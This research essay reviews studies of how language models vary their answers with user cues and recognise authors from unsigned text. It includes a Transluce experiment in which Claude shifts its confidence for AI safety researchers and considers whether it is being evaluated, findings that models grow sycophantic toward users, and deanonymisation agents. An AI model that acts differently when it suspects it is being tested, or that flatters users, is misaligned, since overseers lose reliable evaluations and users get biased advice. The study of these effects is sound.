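To find out why, Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to infer the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

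| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race stated in a note | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name, by name list | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | About 0% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

Most of the time, then, the models didn't name the intended race unless someone had stated it. A simple formula helps to show what follows. Let the difference in treatment under cue c be

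D(c) = r(c) × T + d(c),

where r(c) is how much the cue raises the chance that the model infers the trait, T is the effect of that inference on the answer, and d(c) is the effect of everything else that comes with the cue, such as grammar or sentence length. If d(c) were always zero, a weak cue would produce a smaller difference than a strong one, but never a difference in the opposite direction. The reversals show that d(c) isn't zero. OLMo is the clearest case, because it never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models'.

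T isn't zero either, at least based on the inferences the models reported. In 7 of the 9 combinations, the race a model inferred helped predict its answer even after controlling for the intended race and the reading level of the text. GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,200 more when it inferred that the user was Black rather than White.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues for age, gender and ethnicity across seven models. It reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, which seems to contradict the 0.66. But these correlations compare the models' answers, not their shifts from a baseline. Usual answers differ greatly between questions, so a model can give similar answers under two cues about which symptoms need a doctor, even though the cues shift its advice in different directions.

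Weeber and colleagues' other results agree with those of Tonneau and colleagues. A name in the system prompt (the company's or developer's instructions) produced a significant difference between groups in only one of 24 combinations of task and trait. When users stated the trait in their own message, 20 combinations showed significant differences. For example, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users when the users gave their age. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may take an unprompted "I am 58" as a request to consider the user's age, which is reasonable, since people seldom mention their age for no reason. Real earlier conversations produced significant differences in 9 combinations, and the same differences appeared with another cue in only 2 of those.

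All this weakens the claim that a model responds to a stable trait. Some apparent responses to a trait are responses to the text itself, made without classifying the person. For example, an assistant that is blunt with a professional writer may be blunt with anyone who writes short, confident sentences, and may not have inferred her profession. She could test this by stating her profession in hesitant prose, or by writing confidently while claiming to be a beginner.

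### What the user was talking about before

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, studied which features of an earlier conversation change later advice. They added the same questions about salaries, benefits, law, medicine and politics to the end of tens of thousands of conversations between volunteers and chatbots, and compared the answers of three open models.

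Where groups differed significantly in recommended salary, the gap between the two most different groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The models always chose the most probable next token, so a second run should give the same figure, and the larger gap comes from the content of the conversations rather than from chance in the choice of words.

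Conversation topic was the best predictor of the models' advice. Users who had asked about luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and those who had asked about budget trips or job hunting got lower ones. Some links are hard to explain, such as that between talking about pets and being advised to see a doctor. Topics also explain some of the differences between groups. Younger volunteers talked more about looking for work, which helps to explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. This difference could arise without the models inferring anyone's age. When the researchers asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess the volunteers' traits, it did better than always giving the most common answer only for gender and English proficiency.

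The table gives the average difference in Gemma's recommended salary between two volunteers.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two volunteers from the same group, discussing the same topic, differed by $1,494. A change of topic adds about $180 to that difference, and a change of group adds between $3 and $14. The 22 topics are broad for about 8,000 conversations ("travel" covers both hostels and yachts), so finer categories would explain more of the difference. But much of it must come from the details of particular conversations, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. An anonymous volunteer can therefore get advice that differs noticeably from everyone else's even if the model has not identified her or her group.

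### A chatbot that takes after its user

A chatbot's manner can also change during a conversation. In *Chameleon LLMs*, Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) had GPT-4o mini play users with strong personalities, such as "Chronically Cynical", while one of seven models played a helper with no assigned personality. Each took a 50-item personality questionnaire, talked for ten turns, and took it again with the conversation in its context. The researchers ran 1,000 such conversations for each model.

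The helper's answers tended to move towards the user's personality. The correlation between the user's score and the helper's shift averaged 0.38 for agreeableness and 0.34 for conscientiousness. The user's agreeableness therefore accounted for about 14% of the variation in the helper's shift on that trait. The match was weakest for emotional stability, and anxious or volatile users instead made the helper more agreeable. In longer conversations with one of the models, most of the change came in the first few exchanges. Telling the helper not to imitate the user made no significant difference.

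A questionnaire is an odd way to measure a chatbot's personality. "I am relaxed most of the time" has no clear meaning for a chatbot, and after twenty turns of cynical complaint a model may change its answers without behaving differently in conversation. The published excerpts do show changes in tone, however. For example, one chatbot told a wildly optimistic user "I love your energy!" The users were caricatures, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge. They also found matching shifts when they gave GPT-4o mini 600 real conversations, but the same model estimated the users' personalities from those conversations, so both scores came from the same model reading the same text.

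If the effect is real, a user who is dry and impatient in every chat will draw a similar tone from the model within a few messages each time, even with no saved notes. The user may feel they are talking to someone who already knows them. Saved notes could strengthen this. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes research at MIT and Penn State in which such features often made models more likely to agree with users or mirror their views over long conversations.

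### How much an unknown user could experience

An assistant could treat a completely unknown person in a distinctive way for years. This would depend very little on her first name and more on her phrasing, her usual subjects and anything she says about herself.

It is harder to say how consistently a model would treat the same person, because these experiments compare different people. A better test could use one of the collections that Neplenbroek and colleagues used, which has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people, an average of more than five each. If advice on the same topic was more similar across two conversations by one volunteer than across two by different volunteers, the difference would measure how much consistency a person's manner produces on its own. That would be a baseline for any claim that a model treats somebody consistently because it knows her.

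Most of the large experiments also reveal little about bluntness, because they had models answer with a yes, a no or a number. This makes millions of answers easy to compare but leaves out tone. A model might give two users the same salary figure but word its answer much more kindly to one of them.

These designs also could not have detected stored knowledge of individuals, even if the model had it. The researchers mostly use first names, which rarely identify one person, and average the results over whole lists. If a list of 50 full names included one novelist whom the model recognised, and the model recommended $5,000 more for her, the list's average would rise by $100 and the researchers would report a small difference between groups. To find the novelist, they would have to look at each name separately and compare it with closely matched names.

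Cues about a person's group also can't explain why an assistant would recall a book title that isn't in the context, or correctly name the author of an unsigned paragraph.

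## Recognising an author from unsigned text

If a model correctly names the author of a new, unsigned paragraph, it can't have copied the name from the context or remembered the paragraph from training. Unless it guessed luckily, its weights must connect that writing style or set of interests with that person. This is the reverse of recalling facts about a person when given their name. Earlier models could identify famous authors this way but struggled with lesser-known ones. In April 2026, several people with much smaller public profiles reported that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify them from their writing.

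### Why predicting words rewards guessing the writer

Nobody has to train a model specifically to recognise authors, because a good guess about the writer makes the next word easier to predict. If x is the text so far and a is a possible author, the probability of the next word w is

P(w | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) × P(w | x, a).

The best prediction is an average of what each possible author would write next, weighted by how likely each is to have written the text.

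Suppose a page was written by either Hester Quillane, who uses "whilst" rather than "while" 90% of the time, or her editor, who does so 10% of the time. A model that can't tell them apart gives "whilst" a probability of 0.5, so its prediction error is 1 bit when the word appears. If the earlier sentences raise the model's probability that Quillane is the author to 95%, the probability of "whilst" rises to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and the error falls to about 0.22 bits. The essay *Truesight* argues that models learn to infer a writer's background as a side effect of reducing prediction error. Its title is the AI community's word for this ability.

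In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn an individual author's style. They trained a separate GPT-2 model from scratch on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. But a model trained this way could imitate its author perfectly and still be unable to name her, because that also requires a link between the style and the name.

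Without that link, a model can do little better than guess. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on blog posts, giving them lists of candidate authors identified only by anonymous labels. With 15 candidates and 10 posts by each, the best model got 12 of the 150 posts right (8.0%), compared with 10 (6.7%) expected by chance. A much better model would have failed too, since nothing connected the labels with anyone's writing. The result is useful as a control, but it doesn't measure how well these models recognise style.

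Early reports of models recognising real authors were mostly anecdotal. They go back at least to GPT-4's base model, which OpenAI had trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists some of these reports alongside the 2026 cases.

### Kelsey Piper's tests

The journalist Kelsey Piper privately tested new AI models by checking whether they could identify her as the author of her unpublished writing. They usually gave wrong but flattering answers. She announced on 17 April 2026, in a post quoted by SFist (2026), that a model had passed. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), Piper describes how Claude Opus 4.7 and its competitors responded to five texts.

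| Piper's text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft column on a foreign political comedy, 125 words | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report on a pupil | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K. J. Parker | Not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | Not reported |

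She had turned memory off and used a private chat mode. To check that her account wasn't revealing her identity, she had a friend run the tests on his computer, and she also ran them through the developer interface, which bypasses the chat app's settings. The results were the same, so a saved record is an unlikely explanation.

One reader's attempt to repeat her result shows why such checks matter. At first, Opus 4.7 kept attributing Piper's writing to other people, most of whom he had listed in his personal settings as writers he liked. After he deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper.

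The model failed to identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names. When she submitted messages a close friend had posted in a private chat group, Opus 4.7 instead named Piper and another group member with an online presence. It attributed another friend's writing to a third friend.

Megan McArdle then tried the test for a Washington Post opinion piece, quoted in FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) and Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026). To identify her, Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she had begun almost 20 years earlier, 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel, and as few as 124 words of her eulogy for her mother. McArdle had removed the most specific biographical details from the eulogy, but the rest probably still revealed more about her than a chapter of a novel would.

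Piper concluded that Claude recognises whom it is talking to within a few exchanges. Her tests don't quite show this, because she asked for a name each time, and a model might identify an author only when asked. However, one writer reported that Opus 4.7 named him when he had asked only what his native language was. Recognising an author doesn't necessarily change how a model treats her.

### Attempts to repeat the result

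Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, describes himself as one of the most minor personalities on the internet. He gave Opus 4.7 two paragraphs he had written the day before about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject he had hardly ever mentioned in public, and it reliably named him. The day after he reported this, his success rate fell from at least 90% to about 15%, and he couldn't find out why.

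Other people had mixed results. Some got Stevens's name from the same text, while others got the names of better-known writers from Stevens's online community. One person tried two Claude models, each in an ordinary and a private session, and failed all four times. Another succeeded with four samples of his own writing and failed with four others, and thought the successes had more to do with topic than style. Someone else found that the context of a private chat included his approximate location. If the same was true for Stevens's readers in Britain, their location might have helped the model pick out a British writer from a largely American community.

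These reports are self-selected, like those of the researchers who looked themselves up by name. Counting every attempt partly avoids this problem. Järviniemi's *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) tested the model on unpublished texts he had written within the past month, with no memory files or other instructions. From two short messages, Opus 4.7 gave his full name in 12 of 30 attempts and his surname with the wrong first name in one more. In the other 17, it named a better-known Finnish writer. The messages contained strong clues, because they were about language models recognising authors and mentioned a list of Finns. From a 300-word mathematical proof in Finnish, Opus 4.7 named him in five of six attempts, while the previous version, Opus 4.6, named him in one of six.

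### Topic, circle and fame

Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, offers a less alarming explanation. Piper is well known in a particular niche and writes in the style typical of it, so a model could recognise the niche and simply name its most prominent member. The disagreement is easier to see if we compare two possible authors, A and B:

P(A | x) ÷ P(B | x) = [P(x | A) ÷ P(x | B)] × [P(A) ÷ P(B)].

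The first bracket measures how much better the text fits A than B. The second measures how much more probability the model gave A than B before reading the text, which presumably depends largely on fame. If Mills is right, the first bracket is close to 1 for any two people in the same circle, so the model nearly always gives the more famous one the higher probability.

The wrong guesses about Piper's friends fit this well. Another blogger found that Opus 4.7 confidently attributed his most-read post to Piper. When Järviniemi gave the model one bland sentence and required a guess, its most common answer seemed to be Scott Alexander, a prominent blogger in the same community. When the text contains almost no clues, the second bracket determines the guess. Mills has blogged under his own name for over ten years, but Claude couldn't identify him from a full post, even though he had accidentally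 left in the title of his blog.

Piper's less typical texts are harder for Mills to explain. A fantasy novel doesn't sound like a policy column, and she says her prose at 17 was far worse than it is now. But the old essay described competitive debating, which she acknowledges may have identified her, and she has written publicly about education, the subject of the progress report. The novel is the best evidence of the five, though the model needed four times as many words to identify her from it as from the column. If the model often guesses Piper for any thoughtful essay from her circle, some of the other correct guesses may reflect that tendency more than her style.

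A better test is whether the model names a less famous member of the circle when that person is the author. Järviniemi considers himself clearly less prominent than the Finnish writer the model confused him with, yet the model named him 13 times and the other writer 17 times, counting answers with the wrong first name. When the model saw only one of the two messages, in the original Finnish, the count was 4 to 23. The extra text therefore seems to have made the model more likely to name him, though the change of language may have contributed. In another experiment, he shortened an essay until the model stopped naming him. Removing one sentence, an awkwardly phrased admission that he was anxious about other people's opinions, cut correct answers from 6 in 12 to none in 12.

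Mills could reply that the circle is smaller than it looks, since there can't be many Finnish mathematicians who write about deception in language models. But if a description fits only one person and the weights connect it with his name, that amounts to knowledge of him. The topic-and-circle explanation then describes what the link consists of but doesn't rule it out.

### Fifteen thousand anonymous reviews

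*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested recognition on a much larger scale. Its main collection was 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public. A co-author who had helped run the conference did all the work on the reviews himself, with ethics board approval. The models received one review at a time, with no web access, candidate list or other writing samples.

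Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 5.5, 22% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5% for the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The reviewers wrote four or five reviews each on average, so a model that named only a few prominent reviewers could hardly have been right so often. This is strong evidence that models can link unsigned text to many people who aren't famous outside their field.

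This is weaker evidence that models recognise authors by style, because the subject can also narrow down who wrote a text. Conferences give papers to reviewers who know the subject, and a narrow subject may have only a handful of experts. Desai and colleagues used 34 recent papers to test the effect of topic, counting an answer as correct if it named any co-author. Given five keywords about a paper and asked who worked on that problem, Opus 5.5 named an author for 12% of the papers. The figure was 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% with the full text and a direct question about authorship.

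Topic therefore accounts for much of the success with papers. The remaining 23 points may not all come from style, because the full text also contains more detail about the research and may cite the authors' earlier work. The abstract also contains some of the authors' prose, so style may have helped there too. Nobody ran the same comparison on the conference reviews.

Rewording is another way to separate style from content. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style but keep the meaning. For papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. For a smaller set of private reviews by six people, the accuracy of the two models they tested fell from about 41% to about 15%. The wording seems to have mattered much more in the reviews, though some of the drop may have occurred because the rewritten reviews would have looked AI-written, and models rarely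 name the author of such texts.

Success also depended heavily on how much a person had published. On the discussion site Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the account behind 2% of comments when the user had not posted in the section where the comment appeared during the past year, and 69% when the user had more than 500 posts and comments. It identified the author of 4% of stories by writers with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and of every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there.

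The researchers separately asked the models to rate how familiar a name was, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 recognised none of the conference reviews by people it rated 0, and 76% of those by people it rated 3. This pattern also fits Mills's explanation, because a model that names the best-known member of a circle will be right most often when the author is well known. The correlation with familiarity therefore doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

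In a more helpful experiment, researchers gave Opus 5.5 only a username and the subreddit where the person posts, and had it write two comments in that person's style. They then checked whether the same model would attribute either imitation to that user.

| Reddit accounts | Number | Recognised from an imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name, recognised from real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Familiar name, not recognised from real comments | 219 | 4% |
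| Unfamiliar name, recognised from real comments | 31 | 16% |
| Unfamiliar name, not recognised from real comments | 149 | 0% |

The model failed to recognise more than half of the users with familiar names from their writing, so a familiar name isn't enough for it to recognise the person's writing. This resembles the reversal curse in factual recall. When given the names of users it did recognise, the model could often also imitate something distinctive about their comments, though the same model both wrote and judged the imitations. The distinctive feature could be a favourite topic rather than a style, but either is information about a particular user that goes beyond the general character of the forum.

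Recognition was also fairly stable. Fable 5.2 named the right author in all five runs for 25% of the Reddit comments and in none for 63%. More reasoning mainly helped with accounts the model rated a little familiar, where accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. For very familiar accounts, accuracy stayed close to 90%. A single failed attempt may therefore miss a weak association with the author in the model's weights.

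### The change in Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, and people who had succeeded with Opus 4.7 soon reported that it did worse. Stevens found that it declined to guess far more often and never named him when it did guess. One blogger had mixed results. Opus 4.8 didn't name the blogger in its first twenty guesses about an article that Opus 4.7 had attributed correctly, but it had earlier recognised the same blogger from 500 words of another unpublished post.

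Anthropic may have trained the model not to identify people, or not to guess when it was unsure. Users said the refusals were usually worded as an inability to do the task, which sounds more like training against guessing than a privacy rule. Some also noticed that the model's reasoning came suspiciously close to the right person before the refusal. *Represented but misread* (2026) makes it more plausible in general that a model has abilities it doesn't show. It argues that the training which turns a text predictor into an assistant changes how the model reads out what it represents, though it tests this on telling human writing from AI writing.

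Refusals can also vary without any change in the weights. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they used it through Claude Code, but for only 14 through the developer interface. However, a tendency to refuse doesn't explain why Opus 4.8 was wrong when it did guess, unless training also steered it away from the right name.

Alternatively, Opus 4.8 may have lost some of the ability to recognise authors. One user suggested that it had become worse in general, citing a lower score on a test of running a simulated business. But *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that its score on a mathematics olympiad rose from 69.3 to 96.7, and that its reasoning over very long texts improved greatly. A general decline is therefore unlikely, although its memory for obscure writers could have worsened while its mathematics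 improved. If Opus 4.8 did lose some of the ability, later Claude models regained it, since Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both recognise many authors.

Chance could explain some of the reports too. Stevens's success rate with Opus 4.7 had already fallen to about 15% on one day. He didn't say how many attempts he made, but if Opus 4.8 had the same rate, ten failures in a row would happen about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.2).

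Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both models the same texts by consenting authors many times and having them choose each author from a fixed list of names. *Truesight* recommends multiple-choice tests because a model may hold information that doesn't appear in its open-ended answers. If Opus 4.8 did as well as Opus 4.7 with the list but worse without it, the cause would probably be refusal or difficulty retrieving the name. If it did worse both ways, it would more likely have lost some ability to recognise authors. None of the reports included such a comparison, and there is little evidence of deliberate suppression.

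### The reasons models give

A model can usually explain why it chose a name, but the explanation may have little to do with how it produced that name. Piper found many of the explanations absurd. Claude's explanation for its guess about her film review was that effective altruists, whose movement she writes about, famously love the film, which she doubts. ChatGPT's explanation for her college essay was that it was obviously by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy.

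Järviniemi checked one such reason. The model said it recalled that he had written about a card game called Goofspiel, and he had published some code for the game around the time of the training cutoff. But after he removed the passage that identified the game, the model still named him in all six attempts, so the passage wasn't necessary, though it may have helped.

A model's explanation of how it identified an author can be factually correct without giving the real reason. Desai and colleagues extracted claims from several models' explanations for 2,000 conference reviews. A model with web search found support for 96% of the 5,414 claims it could assess. This shows that the models usually had their facts right, but not that those facts led them to the name. For example, a model could recognise a reviewer by her punctuation and then give an accurate account of her research.

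The explanations still help somewhat in judging whether a guess is right. Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation discussed earlier research, and less often when it discussed the layout of the review. Its stated confidence also helped. On the recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of at least 25%. Stated confidence isn't a useful guide for every model, since DeepSeek reported the highest average confidence of the tested models and was right least often.

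### Systems that search for the author

Other systems identify people by looking them up. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* describes agents that search the web, query databases and reason about what they find to connect a pseudonymous profile with a real person. A post about the work, *Large scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, reports that the agent identified 9 of 125 scientists in a test on anonymised interviews. The researchers checked these matches by hand because there was no list of correct answers.

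An agent that can search for an author may threaten privacy as much or more, but its success need not mean that the model's weights contain anything about the person, because the search brings the identifying information into the context. The agent could identify an author whose first public writing appeared after the model's training cutoff, which Fable 5.2 could not do from an unsigned page alone.

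## Experiments that change only who the user is said to be

Kelsey Piper's tests showed that Claude could identify her from her prose, but did not show whether it would then treat her differently. To find that out, an experimenter has to keep the requests the same and change only who seems to be making them. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published the most direct experiment of this kind in August 2026 through Transluce, an AI research organisation. They gave Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, half of them belonging to real, well-known people, and compared the answers.

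### Four groups of 70

| Group | Who they are | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General population | Invented Americans with ordinary occupations | Kyle Joffrion, student |
| Famous in AI | Real researchers, founders and investors | Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI |
| Affiliation twins | General-population names with a famous AI figure's employer | Kyle Joffrion, MIRI |
| Famous outside AI | Real actors, musicians, athletes and others | Christian Klien, racing driver |

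MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Kyle Joffrion appears twice on purpose, because his MIRI version is Yudkowsky's affiliation twin. Every famous AI figure has one. The twins split the effect of being a famous AI figure into two parts:

famous − public = (famous − twin) + (twin − public).

The first bracket is the effect of the recognisable name, and the second is the effect of the employer. If Claude responded only to a user's employer, the first bracket would be zero.

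The researchers used celebrities to test whether fame matters on its own. They chose them from across the range of popularity in Pantheon, a dataset of globally notable people. Some are household names, and others are footballers whom a model may barely recognise.

The twins control for employer better than for job. Someone at Anthropic could be a lawyer or a cook, whereas Amanda Askell leads the training of Claude's character, so if her name gets a different answer from her twin's, her role may be the reason. The second bracket doesn't fully isolate one difference either, because it also replaces an occupation such as "fast food worker" with the name of an organisation, and a Gmail address with a work one.

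### How the identity reached the model

In the main experiment, the user's identity appeared in three places in Claude Code: the account's e-mail address, a working folder named after the user, and a memory file. The file gave the user's name and employer, or a short job description for people outside AI. It mentioned nothing the user had written or done, so anything Claude used about Yudkowsky's work had to come from its weights. Another version supplied only the e-mail address.

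For most of the famous AI people, the researchers tested two addresses separately. They constructed one from the person's name and employer. The other was an address the person had published, which usually had no connection with their current employer. Only the constructed address can be fairly compared with the twin's, because both follow the same pattern.

To check that Claude could connect these identities with what it had learned in training, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about the user. Given a name and professional background, it recalled specific achievements for 61–71% of the famous users. It sometimes hedged, for example by saying what it knew "if you happen to be the Nico Rosberg", and it hedged more when it had only an e-mail address. So a name in the context can lead Claude to recall facts about the user, at least when the user asks for them. In the main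 tasks, users never asked Claude what it knew about them.

### Four tasks where the user shouldn't matter

One task gave Claude dilemmas, such as whether, when distributing food-bank vouchers to people on a list, to give one to a starving person who isn't on it. Claude answered yes or no, then gave a percentage for how confident it was that it would act that way. The researchers subtracted any figure below 50% from 100, because they thought Claude had probably misread the question and reported its chance of doing the opposite. This would also hide any real doubt that took Claude's confidence below 50%.

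In another task, Claude estimated, without trying to solve it, its chance of solving a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems. It also graded chatbot replies from 1 to 10. Finally, it answered borderline requests, such as how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes. GPT-5.5 judged whether Claude refused, gave substantive help or treated the user with suspicion in each answer, without seeing who the user was supposed to be. Its judgments matched a human judge's on at least 92% of a sample of 25 answers.

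Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other tasks. In each task, Claude answered the same set of roughly 100 items once for each identity. An identity's shift is its average minus the average for the general population, so a shift of zero means Claude treated the person like an ordinary user.

### Small shifts on average

For the famous AI people, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower than for the general population. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. It also used its optional written reasoning more often, by 4 points on the confidence question and 10 points on borderline requests. It refused about as often as for anyone else.

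The twins shifted the answers in the same direction, but by less. An employer in AI therefore has some effect, and a recognisable name adds to it. Fame outside AI seems to have almost no effect on confidence. In a run with reasoning switched off, the average shift was +0.24 points for the celebrities and, depending on the address, about −1.1 or −1.3 for the famous AI people.

These differences are tiny for any one user. A drop of 0.11 is equivalent to Claude taking one mark off one reply in nine. The differences are statistically reliable because each group average combines 70 people and thousands of answers. For the famous AI people, individual shifts in confidence have a spread of about 1.6 points, so the uncertainty of their average is roughly 1.6 ÷ √70, or 0.2 points. The average shift of 1.4 points is about seven times that.

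Claude also seems to have judged the items in much the same way for everyone. Once differences in overall level are accounted for, its rankings for the famous AI group and the public differed on 13 of the 100 dilemmas and 28 of the 100 graded replies. For most items, Claude was slightly harsher or less sure with the famous group but did not change its view of which replies were better.

### A few people with large shifts

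The results differed widely between people. When the user was said to be Askell, Claude's confidence fell by 5.0 points and it reasoned 25 percentage points more often. It was suspicious of her borderline requests 7.3 points less often than average and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. With Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising claims about language models, it was suspicious 14 points more often and gave substantive help 13 points less often. With Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, Claude reasoned before answering 51% of borderline requests, compared with 19% for the general population.

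To tell whether five points of confidence is a lot, we need to know how much ordinary users differ from one another. Zhong and colleagues treat each answer as a sum:

answer = question effect + group effect + person effect + noise.

The noise comes from the random choice of words, which makes Claude give different percentages when the same person asks the same question twice. Averaged over about 100 dilemmas, it has a standard deviation of 0.45 points. Once the researchers had removed it, ordinary users still differed from one another with a standard deviation of 0.44, presumably because their names and jobs have slight effects of the kind described earlier. Independent sources of variation combine by their squares, so the spread we should expect to see among ordinary users is

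√(0.45² + 0.44²) ≈ 0.63 points.

Askell's shift is nearly eight standard deviations from the ordinary user's (5.0 / 0.63 = 7.9). Chance can't plausibly produce a gap that large, even with 280 people to choose from.

Askell looks less exceptional beside the other famous AI people. Their treatment under their constructed addresses varies noticeably, with a standard deviation of 1.54 points after noise is removed, or about 1.6 points with noise included (√(0.45² + 1.54²)). Askell is at one end of the range, 3.6 points below the group's average of −1.4. That is a little over two standard deviations, about what we would expect for the most extreme member of any group of 70.

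The spread among the famous AI people may be better evidence for person-specific treatment than Askell's result, since it is three and a half times the spread among ordinary users and doesn't depend on picking out a striking case. But the famous AI people also work for different organisations, which could account for some of the spread. The twins have the same range of employers, so their spread would show how much, but the researchers did not estimate it.

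The results for suspicion are noisier. The same calculation gives an expected standard deviation of √(2.77² + 1.04²), or about 3 points, among ordinary users. Bender's 14-point difference is still far larger than that. Askell drew 11 points less suspicion under her published address but only 3.3 points less under the constructed one, which is barely more than one standard deviation. Her confidence results differ less between the two addresses, at −4.5 and −5.5 points respectively.

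### Whether a trait could explain it

The researchers also ranked all 280 identities by how much each one shifted five outcomes. The 23 AI safety researchers on the list took all of the top five places and eight of the top ten. They are about a third of the 70 famous AI people, so if fame in AI were all that mattered, they would take about three of the top ten places. Such a strong pattern by profession suggests that Claude is responding to a trait, and it may answer differently when the user is the kind of person who studies how models behave.

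Zhong and colleagues tested this by giving that trait to people Claude couldn't know. They took 32 of the invented employees of leading AI companies and varied one sentence about their work. In one version, the user at Anthropic worked on routing requests to its computers. In another, the user built tests of reasoning and coding ability. In the last, the user "red-teams deployed Claude assistants for misaligned behavior", which means trying to make Claude misbehave to find its faults. With that sentence, Claude's confidence fell by 3.82 points, much more than it did for the average famous AI person. Invented users with this job therefore produced most of the shift that Askell did.

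The researchers then repeated the comparison with Claude's written reasoning switched off.

| User | Shift with reasoning | Shift without reasoning | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown employee who tests Claude for misbehaviour | −3.82 | −1.70 | 45% |
| Famous AI people, constructed addresses | −1.34 | −1.07 | 80% |
| Famous AI people, published addresses | −1.52 | −1.26 | 83% |
| Askell, constructed address | −5.49 | −5.02 | 91% |
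| Askell, published address | −4.53 | −4.84 | 107% |

More than half of the effect of the job description disappeared, while most of the effect of a recognised name remained. The job description also prompted much more discussion in Claude's reasoning. For some of the invented employees, Claude considered whether it was being evaluated in 48% of responses and who the user was in 25%. The researchers conclude that the two effects come from at least partly different mechanisms, and that stated expertise alone can't explain the effect of a recognised person.

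The first conclusion seems right. The second is harder to accept in general, because a trait can affect an answer without appearing in written reasoning. Askell's name could lead the model to classify her as an alignment researcher and so lower its confidence, all within its activations. Switching off reasoning shows how much of an effect depends on written reasoning, but not whether it depends on the person or on her type.

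Even with reasoning off, the job description lowered confidence by 1.70 points, more than the average famous AI person did. The trait of expertise is therefore enough to explain a shift as large as the group's average, but not Askell's, which is about three times the job description's effect when reasoning is off.

However, one sentence about testing Claude is a poor match for Askell's public record. She leads the training of Claude's character, and the dilemmas are about how Claude would behave. A closer control would be an invented employee with the same job. If that employee also produced a five-point drop, the role would explain it. But as with Hester Quillane's book reviews, the description would fit only one person, so the experimenter would be describing Askell under another name.

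The opposite results for Askell and Bender are hard to explain by a single trait such as "AI researcher". Someone who favours a trait explanation can divide AI researchers into those who build these models and those who criticise them. Each such division explains more of the results and leaves fewer people in each group.

A user's identity could also be a clue to the situation. A famous safety researcher who asks Claude what it would do in a dilemma is more likely to be testing it than a fast-food worker who asks the same question. Claude may be responding to the likelihood of a test, in which case it would respond the same way to anything else that suggested one.

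### A match between the user and the question

The questions may also help explain the near-zero result for celebrities. Three of the four tasks are about AI models, so they suit an AI researcher much better than a racing driver. Research on flattery suggests that such a match between user and topic can matter a lot.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people, each designed to get a model to agree with one of those people when it shouldn't. They tested 14 models on each message in three conditions: with no profile, after a one-paragraph profile of the person it was written for, and after a profile of somebody else. The right profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.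 The wrong profile hardly changed the rate.

None of these people exist, so the models had no stored knowledge of them. A response can depend closely on whose description is in the context even if the model knew nothing about that person beforehand. In the Transluce experiment, the famous figures and their twins had equally bare descriptions, so a richer profile can't explain the difference between them, but a match between the question and what the name suggests still could. Asking Claude to grade advice on racing for Christian Klien and for an invented driver would be a fairer test of whether celebrities get special treatment.

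### The same test on other models

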